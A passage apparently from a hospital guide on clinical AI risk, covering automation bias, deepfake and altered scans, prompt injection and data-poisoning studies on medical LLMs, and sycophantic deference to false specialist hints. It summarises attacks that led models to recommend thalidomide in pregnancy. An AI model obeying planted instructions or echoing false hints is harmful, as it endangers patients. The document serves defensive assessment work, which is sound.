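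The remaining difference of 17 points may be due to seeing the wrong suggestion, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. Seeing suggestions helped overall, as physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3% without them. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

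The size of the effect matters more to a hospital than whether it is called automation bias, because the patient suffers the same harm either way. The distinction could still affect the remedy, because if clinicians treat AI much as they treat a trusted colleague, warnings about machines may do less good than a habit of checking any second opinion.

### Outcomes that contradict the advice

Clinicians might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to the drug, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. After each decision,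 they saw whether the patient had recovered.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
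| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false label led physicians to withhold a useful drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in patients for whom the AI had recommended it.

The ratings suggest one reason why they didn't learn, which is that a clinician who consistently follows advice may never see the cases that would show it is wrong. In the first experiment, physicians had treated about half of the "less sensitive" patients and rated the drug almost correctly for them. They overrated it for the "highly sensitive" patients, but they had treated all but about three of those 30, so they had almost no untreated cases for comparison.

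Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history, and had not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental, so deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. The treatment figures also average all 60 patients, including the first few, when the physicians had little evidence to learn from. However, the physicians gave their ratings at the end, after seeing all the outcomes.

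Physicians' attitudes to AI, measured only in the first experiment, had no detectable effect on which patients they treated. A staff survey about trust in AI may therefore be a poor way to identify who will accept its errors.

An earlier version of the experiment is relevant to the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In 2025, the experimenters gave the task to members of the public without explicitly saying that the labels came from an AI, and found similar results. This suggests that a false label can mislead people even when they aren't explicitly told it came from an AI. Because the participants were members of the public, the earlier version doesn't show whether mentioning AI makes the effect stronger in physicians.

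### Drafts that clinicians send or sign

When software drafts the text, a clinician accepts a wrong result by sending the reply or signing the note with the error still in it. Researchers have mostly counted edits rather than uncorrected errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. The supplier's measure of editing was available for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

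These figures don't show how many faulty notes the physicians signed, because an unedited note may have been correct, and a physician may edit a note heavily but miss its only dangerous error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few studies have compared real drafts with the notes that clinicians finalized.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In pilots in live records systems, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This is mildly reassuring because few drafts were sent unedited, but clinicians who edit a draft for tone can still overlook a wrong dose, and pilot users may be more careful than later users. Hospitals need to know what share of faulty drafts clinicians send without correcting the fault, but few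 estimates have been published.

The nearest substitute comes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed the notes. Human review may work less well on LLM drafts, because a model's mistake can read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical. The paper also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At 20 visits a day, that would take an hour and a half, and a busy clinician may well spend less.

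The same review notes that omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to recognize that something is absent. Some evidence points to a similar problem with images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, though he rates the evidence of such harm as coming from single or limited studies. In the radiography study, students correctly identified abnormal examinations 63.3% of the time before any feedback and 59.9% afterward. But when the program missed an abnormality, it explicitly reported "no pathology", so the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of a silent omission.

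### The break-even error rate

An AI that sometimes misleads its users may still make them more accurate on average. Suppose users' accuracy rises by *g* points when the AI is right and falls by *l* points when it is wrong, and the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The average change in accuracy is then (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*, which is positive when *e* is below *g* / (*g* + *l*). The table applies the formula to the figures from Rainey and colleagues.

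| Group | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% |
| Students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% |

The break-even rate is useful mainly for comparing groups, and it suggests that students have less margin than qualified staff. It does not show that a program that is wrong three times out of four is acceptable. Rainey and colleagues measured the gain and loss with a program that was wrong in 43% of examinations, and both would change at a very different error rate. Participants' average trust had already fallen by 0.7 on a five-point scale by the end of the study. Participants also began at only 49% on the examinations the program got right, so they had more room to improve on those than on those it got wrong.

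The formula also treats every correct decision as equally valuable. If a program were wrong in 5% of 1,000 examinations, then based on the figures for all participants, users would make about 127 more correct decisions when it was right and two or three fewer when it was wrong. Their accuracy would rise by more than 12 percentage points. But perhaps most of the 127 would only spare a patient an unnecessary splint, while one of the two or three would leave a child with an untreated elbow fracture.

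One way to include severity is to assume that each lost correct decision does *k* times as much harm as each gained one does good. The break-even rate is then *g* / (*g* + *k* × *l*). It falls to 22% for all participants and 12% for students if *k* is 10, and to 5% and 3% if *k* is 50. Nobody can measure *k* exactly, but a department can check whether using its AI is still justified across a plausible range of values.

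An average can also hide harm to particular groups of patients. Errors often cluster. Stroke software's misses, for example, cluster in the M2 branches, so patients with an M2 blockage could be worse off with the software even if patients as a whole were better off. A hospital should therefore calculate the gain and loss separately for each group in which it has reason to expect more errors.

### Why experiments may not predict practice

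The advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a working product. It was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, 9 of 21 X-ray examinations and 3 of 6 written cases. When Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they again planted errors in half of the cases.

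Researchers make errors more common in experiments than in practice because they would need a huge number of cases to study rare ones. But frequent errors can put users on guard. Someone who has just caught two mistakes will look harder for a third, whereas a radiologist who has seen 200 correct results in a row may hardly check the next one. Clinicians could therefore accept wrong results more often in practice than in experiments.

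Other differences have the opposite effect, making participants more likely to accept a wrong result in a study than in practice. A participant reading a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and no one comes to harm if they are careless. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own errors.

Screening trials give a better idea of the overall effect. Sánchez summarizes MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, with the same specificity. AI can therefore improve screening even though wrong suggestions badly mislead radiologists in laboratory studies. But these totals don't show how often the radiologists in the trial accepted the AI's errors.

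### Making a local estimate

Since published rates vary so much, a hospital has to make its own estimate for each important use of AI:

1. Choose one AI result and one decision that depends on it, such as a stroke flag and the request for a transfer.
2. Estimate how often the result is wrong, using local cases in which the truth has since become clear. Count false alarms and misses separately, and grade each by the harm it could do.
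3. Give typical users a set of cases that includes some of these errors. Let half of the users see each case with the AI result and half without it, then swap the groups for other cases.
4. Count the decisions that match the AI's error in both conditions, and subtract the rate without AI from the rate with it.
5. Multiply the number of wrong results a year by that difference, and then by the share of bad decisions that no later step would catch.

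The estimate depends on what counts as a match with the AI's wrong result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study with trainee doctors, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's specific wrong suggestion. It scores the BI-RADS category and the management plan separately, which is useful because a trainee may accept a wrong category and still arrange the right follow-up.

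Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 AI results a year and 3% of them, or 300, are wrong. In a test on cases where the AI is wrong, clinicians make the same wrong decision 50% of the time with AI and 30% without it. The AI would cause about 60 extra wrong decisions a year (300 × 0.20). If a later reading catches 80% of these in time, about 12 remain. The hospital should also calculate the gain from the 9,700 correct results in the same way, and consider how serious the 12 remaining wrong decisions could be before making any comparison.

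For drafted text, a reviewer can take a random sample of drafts, mark the faults in each and check which faults remain in the version the clinician sent or signed. The sample has to include both edited and unedited drafts. The reviewer also needs the patient's record and, for notes, a recording of the visit if there is one, because omissions can't be found by reading the draft alone.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If users accept none of the planted errors in 40 readings, the true rate could still be about 7%, or higher if the readings came from only a few people. Repeating the calculation at half and double the measured acceptance rate would show whether the decision about the AI would change. The hospital should also repeat the readings without AI from time to time, because clinicians may lose some unaided skill as they get used to the system.

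## Finding where a result can be altered and whether anyone would notice

Manipulation has no error rate to measure, so a hospital has to look for weak points by tracing one result from its source to the screen. At each point where the content could change, the hospital should ask who has access, what the clinician would see and what might reveal the change.

People notice an altered result by comparing it with something the attacker did not change, such as last year's scan, the original referral letter or the patient's own account. If an assessor can't name any such comparison for a point where the result could be altered, clinicians probably won't notice a change there.

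### The map of entry points

| Place | Who could have access | What the clinician would see | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or record | Staff with permission to edit, firms that maintain the scanner or archive, linked clinics, an intruder using any of their accounts | An ordinary scan or chart, and an AI result that agrees with it | An earlier scan, symptoms that don't fit, a repeat test |
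| Other text the model reads | Anyone who can send the hospital a document or message | A fluent summary or recommendation | The source document, if somebody reads it |
| Training or retrieval data | Authors of material that developers collect, the supplier's staff, editors of the hospital's reference library | Sound answers on most subjects and false ones on a few | A guideline from an independent source; the same odd advice for many patients |
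| Instructions or rules | The supplier's developers and managers, the hospital's own administrators | A normal alert in the usual format | A shift in how often the alert appears or in what doctors prescribe |
| Transfer to the screen | Network administrators, cloud and app suppliers, an intruder | A different result, or none | A mismatch between what the system sent and what arrived |

People outside the radiology staff can also reach a scan. In the typical hospital network that *CT-GAN* (2019) describes, the image archive also serves workstations in other departments, and an office computer with internet access connects to it for scheduling. Some scans arrive on discs that patients bring. *CT-GAN* also cites a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders, so a list of people who can reach a scan should include those with legitimate access.

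An altered scan misleads both the software and the doctor. Opening the full images is a good way to check for a false flag, but not when the scan itself has been altered, because the images then support the flag. If an intruder changes only the flag on its way to the phone, the scan stays intact and the radiologist's usual reading should expose the change, though perhaps too late for a stroke patient.

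More people can alter the text a model reads than any other part of the system, because a patient or an outside clinic can add to it without a password. A doctor could find planted words by reading the full text, but hospitals use summaries to save doctors that reading. Far fewer people can change a system's instructions or alert rules, but one edit there affects every patient. Each alert would look normal to the doctor who receives it, and a pharmacist who reviews prescriptions across the hospital might notice the pattern first.

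An intruder who suppresses an alert during transfer leaves a blank like any other.

When a hospital fills in the table for its own products, it should enter specific names rather than categories. For example, it should find out which accounts can overwrite a stored scan and whether the supplier can change an alert threshold remotely without telling anyone.

### Wholly synthetic X-rays

An attacker could substitute a wholly synthetic image or alter a real one, keeping the patient's anatomy and changing only the part that matters for the diagnosis. A study of how well doctors detect one kind of fake doesn't show how well they would detect the other. Both also differ from a model's misreading of a genuine image. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes the accuracy of an interpretation from the authenticity of the evidence in this way.

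The best-known recent study, by Tordjman and colleagues, appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026 and used only fully synthetic fakes. Seventeen radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them real and half AI-generated (RSNA, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, 2026). *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) describes the study's three phases.

In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave a diagnosis for each, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated 77 of them. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported AI-generated images. That figure doesn't measure how many of the fakes they spotted.

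In the second phase, the researchers told the radiologists about the fakes and asked them to sort the images into real and AI-generated. The radiologists were right 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Guessing would have given about 50%. The 75% combines fakes correctly identified with real images correctly accepted, so it does not show how many fakes the radiologists mistook for real images. The third phase used 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a program that Stanford researchers built for that purpose. Average accuracy was 70%.

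Radiologists with more years of experience were not measurably better at spotting the fake X-rays, although specialists in bones and joints did better than their colleagues. Blum adds that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and clean fractures, but forgers could use these same signs to make their fakes more convincing.

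Software did not reliably detect the fake images either. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the accuracy of four LLMs on the ChatGPT images. GPT-4o scored 85% and GPT-5 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the two most accurate models, so those models might do worse on images from elsewhere.

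A wholly synthetic X-ray would be a poor way to attack a particular patient with earlier scans on file, because the anatomy wouldn't match those scans. It is better suited to a false insurance claim, one of the risks Tordjman raised, or to a patient with no previous images.

### Altered scans

Researchers had tested altering real scans years earlier. In the *CT-GAN* experiment, three radiologists read 80 lung CT scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them, adding cancer to 30 and removing it from 30. The added cancers fooled the radiologists 99.2% of the time and the removals 95.8%. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise near one removal. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them 70% of the time and removals 90%.

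*CT-GAN* also showed that an outsider could reach the scans. With one hospital's permission, the researchers intercepted the scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner. The hospital's internal traffic was readable, and the company that supplied its image archive told them that encrypting such traffic was not common practice. That was in 2019 and may no longer apply, so a hospital should check its own network.

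*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested altered mammograms on both software and people. A breast cancer program that had classified 363 of the original images correctly got 251 of them (69.1%) wrong after they were altered. Removing a cancer misled the program more often (42 of 44 cases) than adding one (209 of 319), and a missed cancer is usually the more dangerous error. Five breast radiologists, asked only whether each image was real, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

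Both studies used image technology that is now outdated, and both had few readers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays that showed disease and 1,280 synthetic ones. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images (sensitivity) and accepted 92.4% of the real ones as real (specificity).

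The detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers made the fakes. The radiologists detected 56.1% of the images that the model generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when the model also received a normal X-ray from a real person of similar age and the same sex. The second method comes close to adding disease to a healthy patient's X-ray, although the model still generates the whole image.

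A second reader might not settle whether an image is fake. For the fakes based on a real X-ray, the four radiologists agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two readers would therefore catch more fakes than one, but they would often disagree about which images to suspect.

### What inspection by eye would achieve

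The table uses an assumed frequency of one false image in 10,000, since nobody knows the true frequency and many hospitals may have no false images. The sensitivity and specificity come from Wang and colleagues.

| Per million images | Number |
|---|---|
| False images | 100 |
| False images that readers suspect | 45 |
| False images that readers accept | 55 |
| Real images | 999,900 |
| Real images that readers suspect | about 76,000 |
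| Share of suspicions that are correct | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 |

The hospital would have to investigate about 1,700 suspicious images for every fake it found, and it would still miss more than half of the fakes. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Catching more of the false images would help much less than raising fewer false alarms. Even if readers caught all 100 false images, only about one alarm in 760 would be correct if they suspected as many real ones as before. For half of the alarms to be correct at the original sensitivity, readers could wrongly suspect no more than one real image in about 22,000. Nothing in these studies suggests that people can be that accurate. Zhou and colleagues showed their five radiologists 100 genuine mammograms without saying whether any were fake, and the radiologists recognized between 53 and 92 of them as real. Practice at spotting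 fakes may help a little, but it would have to cut false alarms by a factor of more than 1,000.

The experiment probably overstates how often radiologists would raise false alarms in ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues had asked them to look for fakes and four out of five images were synthetic. A radiologist with a full list of patients rarely wonders whether a scan is genuine, and so would raise fewer false alarms. They would also detect fewer fakes, as suggested by the ten radiologists who reported nothing in the first phase of the *Radiology* study.

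The calculation also covers only how an image looks. A doctor has a much better reason for suspicion when a scan shows a large tumor and the patient's scan a month ago was clear, and hospitals should make it easy to question such a result. But the main control has to be checking where the image came from and whether it has changed since, for example with a digital signature that the scanner attaches.

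### Planted instructions

A hidden instruction only has to influence the model, so it doesn't have to look like a genuine scan or a plausible letter. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and LLMs, half with an attack and half without. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, during pregnancy.

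The main experiment in this *JAMA Network Open* study used three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The researchers also tested three larger models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the attack worked in 14 of 15 conversations. This second test was small and used a single pregnancy scenario, but it gives no reason to think the larger models were immune.

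These percentages describe what happens once the planted text has reached the model, not how often an attacker could get it there. There was also no clinician checking the model's output before it reached the patient. Most doctors would reject a recommendation for thalidomide in pregnancy, but they might well miss a slightly raised dose of a common drug.

An attack can succeed without causing serious harm. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a test that distinguishes successful attacks from seriously harmful ones. They rate the harm each answer could do from 0 to 4. An attack counts as successful if the rating is 2 or more, and as a clinical harm event if it is 3 or more. Some attacks are in the user's question, and others are in a document the model has retrieved, such as a false update to a guideline.

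| Model | Attack in the question: success / severe harm | Attack in a retrieved document: success / severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% / 68.7% | 59.4% / 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% / 86.6% | 59.4% / 37.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 98.5% / 94.0% | 59.4% / 39.1% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% / 94.0% | 92.2% / 64.1% |

Attacks through a retrieved document succeeded equally often against the first three models in the table, but only one answer in 64 from Qwen-2.5-32B was rated severely harmful, compared with more than a third from the other two. A hospital that compared products by attack success alone would rate the three as equally safe. The last two models are medical versions, so training on medical text evidently does not guarantee resistance.

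The absolute rates are uncertain. Another LLM rated the answers, and the researchers counted the 27% of its ratings that were unusable as unsafe, which may have inflated the rates. When a different LLM did the rating, the ranking of models under attacks through documents changed considerably in one of two comparisons. Each retrieved-document test also began with the false document already supplied to the model.

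All 13 models in the test were open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, from the Qwen, Llama, Mixtral, MedGemma, Meditron, BioMistral and MMed families. Neither study covers models released in 2026. These may resist better, but a hospital would need results for the exact version it uses, tested with the documents and instructions the model will receive in practice.

### Poisoned training and reference material

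Planted instructions affect a model only while it is reading them, but false training data can affect every later answer on a subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a widely used training collection with medical misinformation and trained models on the altered collection. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), or one in 100,000, was enough to make the models more likely to repeat medical errors.

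The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model, since false material about one vaccine or drug may affect few of the questions. To discover the tampering, someone has to ask the model about that vaccine or drug.

The researchers trained these models themselves, and the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a commercial model because they don't control its training or its training data. So the study shows that a small dose can work, but not that any product on sale contains one. Newer models might be more or less vulnerable, depending partly on how carefully their developers filter the data.

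Attackers may also tamper with a model after its main training. Hospitals and suppliers often adapt a finished model by training it on additional examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers both this route and malicious prompts. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the original training. The map should name the person who prepares the fine-tuning examples, who may work for the hospital or a small contractor.

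Retrieval data is easier for a hospital to inspect because staff can open the guideline the model retrieved. If a summary of a drug policy looks wrong, a pharmacist can compare the copy in the retrieval library with the one on the publisher's site. This works only if the system shows which document it used and the comparison copy comes from outside that library.

### Distortion without an attacker

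Some of the same weaknesses also produce false results by accident. A model that follows a planted sentence may also follow a mistaken one, and medical records contain many errors. For example, a doctor writes "possible epilepsy" after a single faint, a colleague copies the note without the word "possible", and three years later a summary lists epilepsy as an established condition.

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested how far such a suggestion can steer a model. They gave five models 200 diagnostic cases involving the teeth, mouth and jaws, half with an image and half in text only. Each case came in three versions, the first with no hint. The second added a sentence linking the finding to a plausible but wrong diagnosis, as an old note might. The third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

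Without a hint, the models were correct in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the model. With the specialist's supposed opinion, this fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%. The odds that a model would accept the wrong diagnosis were almost three times as high when the hint was attributed to a specialist as when it had no named source. In the specialist version, the models' stated confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so a clinician couldn't have used it as a warning.

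The models were ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, as available in March 2026. The newer generation can therefore still be steered this way, at least in standard mode. The researchers asked each question only once and did not turn on extended reasoning, which might have helped.

A model can reasonably give weight to a specialist's opinion, since specialists are usually right. A junior doctor might also change their answer after hearing one. The study didn't test correct hints, so it can't show how often deferring to them would have improved the diagnosis. The review of medical deepfakes cites an older test of GPT-4V on 206 clinical images, in which the model's first diagnosis was correct 8.3% of the time without clinical context and 29.1% with it. Removing all context would therefore discard useful information along with the errors.

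The risk is greatest when a doctor enters their own guess and the output repeats it in what looks like a second opinion. Suppose a dentist asks whether a shadow on the jaw could be an ameloblastoma, a rare tumor, and the model's answer is yes. The answer may be right, but it supports the diagnosis less than it would have if the dentist hadn't suggested it. Image software can have a similar problem. For example, the stroke program lets users enter the affected side of the brain.

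An assessor can test whether false details alter a result by running the same case several times and changing one detail each time. One version might contain a wrong guess from the clinician, another an outdated diagnosis, and a third the wrong side of the body. If the result changes to match the false detail, the assessor should check whether the screen shows the clinician that the detail influenced it. The test should also include some correct guesses, since a system that ignored everything clinicians entered would be no safer.

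### The alert that a drug company paid for

The clearest case of deliberately slanted computer advice in real care comes from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic health records software to medical practices. The case didn't involve a hacker or a learned model. The software showed doctors alerts during patient visits that suggested what to do next. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (US Department of Justice, 2020) describes how drug companies paid to influence these alerts.

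Practice Fusion admitted that it solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in return for using its software to influence prescribing. According to the Justice Department, it asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors covered the opioid scheme, and a civil settlement also covered allegations about alerts that other drug companies sponsored.

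According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind the alerts and the criteria for when they appeared, and in some cases the companies drafted the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors who used the software wrote many prescriptions after seeing these alerts, though some would no doubt have prescribed the same drugs anyway.

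On the map, this case belongs under instructions or rules, and the people responsible were authorized to change them. Encryption would not have helped, because the software did what its owner intended. A digital signature would only have confirmed that the alert came from Practice Fusion. A doctor could not have found the cause by checking the patient's record, because the record was accurate and the bias was in the rule. To find it, someone would have had to compare the alert with an independent guideline or ask who had paid for it.

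Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules, which people could read and compare with a guideline. In an LLM, a commercial preference could be in the instructions, the reference library or the training, and it might show only as a tendency to mention one drug first. This is an inference from the Practice Fusion case, but buyers can already ask suppliers who funds the content and who is allowed to change it.

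### Whether it has reached patients

If rule-based software counts as AI, Practice Fusion is a confirmed case of a manipulated result reaching patient care. There appears to be no confirmed public case involving systems that learn from data, and the evidence on those systems comes from simulated conversations, test collections, reader studies and the scan of a dummy. In 2026, Tordjman still described hackers adding false data to medical records as a future possibility.

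The lack of known cases of manipulation is only weak evidence that there have been none. Radiologists miss many altered images even when looking for them, and a false summary may not show what caused it. Unless the hospital keeps the original scan or letter for comparison, it would probably record a successful manipulation as an ordinary software error.

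## Choosing what to show beside the result

Once a hospital knows which results its clinicians misread or wrongly accept, it can start by changing what the screen shows. Most hospitals cannot rewrite a supplier's display themselves, but they can ask for changes before they buy, adjust the settings, and control the wording in their own record system and patient lists.

### Wording the result and its absence

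A stroke program can word a flag as a finding ("occlusion detected"), a suspicion ("possible blockage in the right M1") or a task ("read this scan first"). The first wording sounds like a diagnosis. The other two can appear on the same line, and together they describe what triage software is for.

When the software shows nothing, the problem is harder to fix because there is no text to correct. The software needs different messages for "analyzed, nothing suspected" and "not analyzed", and the first should list the arteries it covers. But if the app sent a notification for every scan, the important ones would get lost. At Mount Sinai, doctors would have received almost seven times as many messages. A status line in the patient list would be enough for analyzed scans, with a notification only when the analysis fails.

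AI-drafted text needs the same care. Writing "Allergies: none mentioned in the four documents searched" takes more space than omitting the heading, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for "no allergies".

A permanent warning such as "not for diagnosis" looks the same on every scan, so readers soon stop noticing it. The limitations worth showing on screen are those that affect what the reader does next, and the rest can go in the manual.

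### A number, a category or both

A number lets a clinician distinguish a borderline case from an extreme one, but people may read it as a probability even if it isn't one. A category is quicker to read and can be tied to an action, but it hides differences between cases in the same category and makes cases just either side of a cutoff look more different than they are.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype that predicts whether a patient with chronic heart failure is about to deteriorate, and shows the risk as both a percentage and a band. The low band runs from 0% to 33%, and the prototype recommends routine checks for patients in it. Most doctors would not call a one-in-three risk of imminent deterioration low, so a doctor who read only the label could be badly misled. Showing the percentage beside the label at least lets the doctor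 see how high the risk is.

If a hospital has checked the score against its own patients, the best option is probably to show a category with its observed frequency, such as "high: 8 in 10 patients in this band had a blockage". If it hasn't, the hospital should show the category alone and avoid anything that looks like a percentage.

### Showing uncertainty

A result can be uncertain in two ways that call for different responses. If the model gives a well-calibrated risk of 50%, the doctor may need another test to find out whether the patient has the disease. If the scan is unlike anything in the model's training data, the 50% may be meaningless, and the doctor should set it aside. If both results were simply labeled "uncertain", the doctor would have to guess which response is right.

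One way to show the first kind is a middle category. The Korean comparison reported JLK LVO's performance at thresholds of 0.07 and 0.5. About 24 of the 176 patients scored between the two, and roughly four of them had an occlusion. If these patients had been put in a middle category, doctors would have had 24 more scans to read early, and the share of occlusions among the remaining unflagged scans would have fallen from about 7% to 5%. Another hospital would have to check the thresholds on its own scans. A middle category also needs its own action, or people will treat it as a weak "no".

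LLMs present a different problem because their prose can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about errors that AI states confidently. One participant, a surgeon, said you can usually tell when a junior doctor is making a mistake, partly from the uncertainty in their voice. Sánchez finds it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies he identified had tested this directly.

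A model's stated confidence may not help clinicians spot its errors. When the LLMs in the dental radiology test received a false specialist opinion, their stated confidence did not indicate their errors. A confidence figure is worth displaying only if testing has shown that it is lower when the model is wrong.

Researchers have paid little attention to uncertainty displays in imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and only two covered methods based on uncertainty.

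### What a heatmap shows

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. It doesn't show what the model detected there, whether the colored area is diseased, or where a lesion ends. It also doesn't show that the uncolored areas are healthy.

For example, an experiment involving patients with respiratory failure included deliberately biased models, whose explanatory heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who sees color over the bones can tell that something other than the lungs influenced the prediction. To reject the result, the doctor also has to work out, without help from the heatmap, that thin bones are a sign of age, that the model may be using age as evidence of disease, and that its prediction for this patient is therefore unreliable.

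A heatmap can also highlight the right place when the result is wrong. If a stroke program mistakes a sharp bend in an artery for a blockage, the heatmap would probably highlight the bend, and the doctor would still have to decide what it is.

### What a SHAP list shows

For scores based on measurements, software often lists the factors that raised or lowered the prediction. A common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs.

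Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of deterioration for the average ward patient. For one patient, it predicts 20% given only their low blood pressure, 14% given only their fast breathing, and 34% given both. Low blood pressure adds 10 points if it is included first and 20 if it is included second (34 − 14), so SHAP assigns it the average, 15 points. Fast breathing adds 4 points if included first and 14 if included second, so SHAP assigns it 9. The two values add up to the 24-point difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's.

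A factor list such as "blood pressure +15, breathing rate +9" shows a nurse how much each input added to the model's risk score. It doesn't show that low blood pressure is causing the deterioration, that raising it would cut the risk by 15 points, or that the reading was correct. If the cuff had slipped, the false reading would still be at the top of the list, but seeing it there might prompt the nurse to check the cuff. The best use of a factor list may be to show which input most needs checking.

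The calculation also depends on how the software fills in an input that it treats as unknown. This is one reason two explanation methods can give different lists for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the tool correctly predicted deterioration, and two methods each listed three main factors. The vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

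These clinicians weren't very concerned about the discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. But at the bedside, nobody knows yet whether an alert is accurate. If a nurse looks at the factors to decide whether to believe it, the answer could depend on which method the supplier chose.

### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong results

The most direct test is the respiratory failure experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which gave hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients along with AI predictions. According to a trade-press summary, OR Manager's *Study* (2023), the experiment had 457 participants, half of whom also received explanations.

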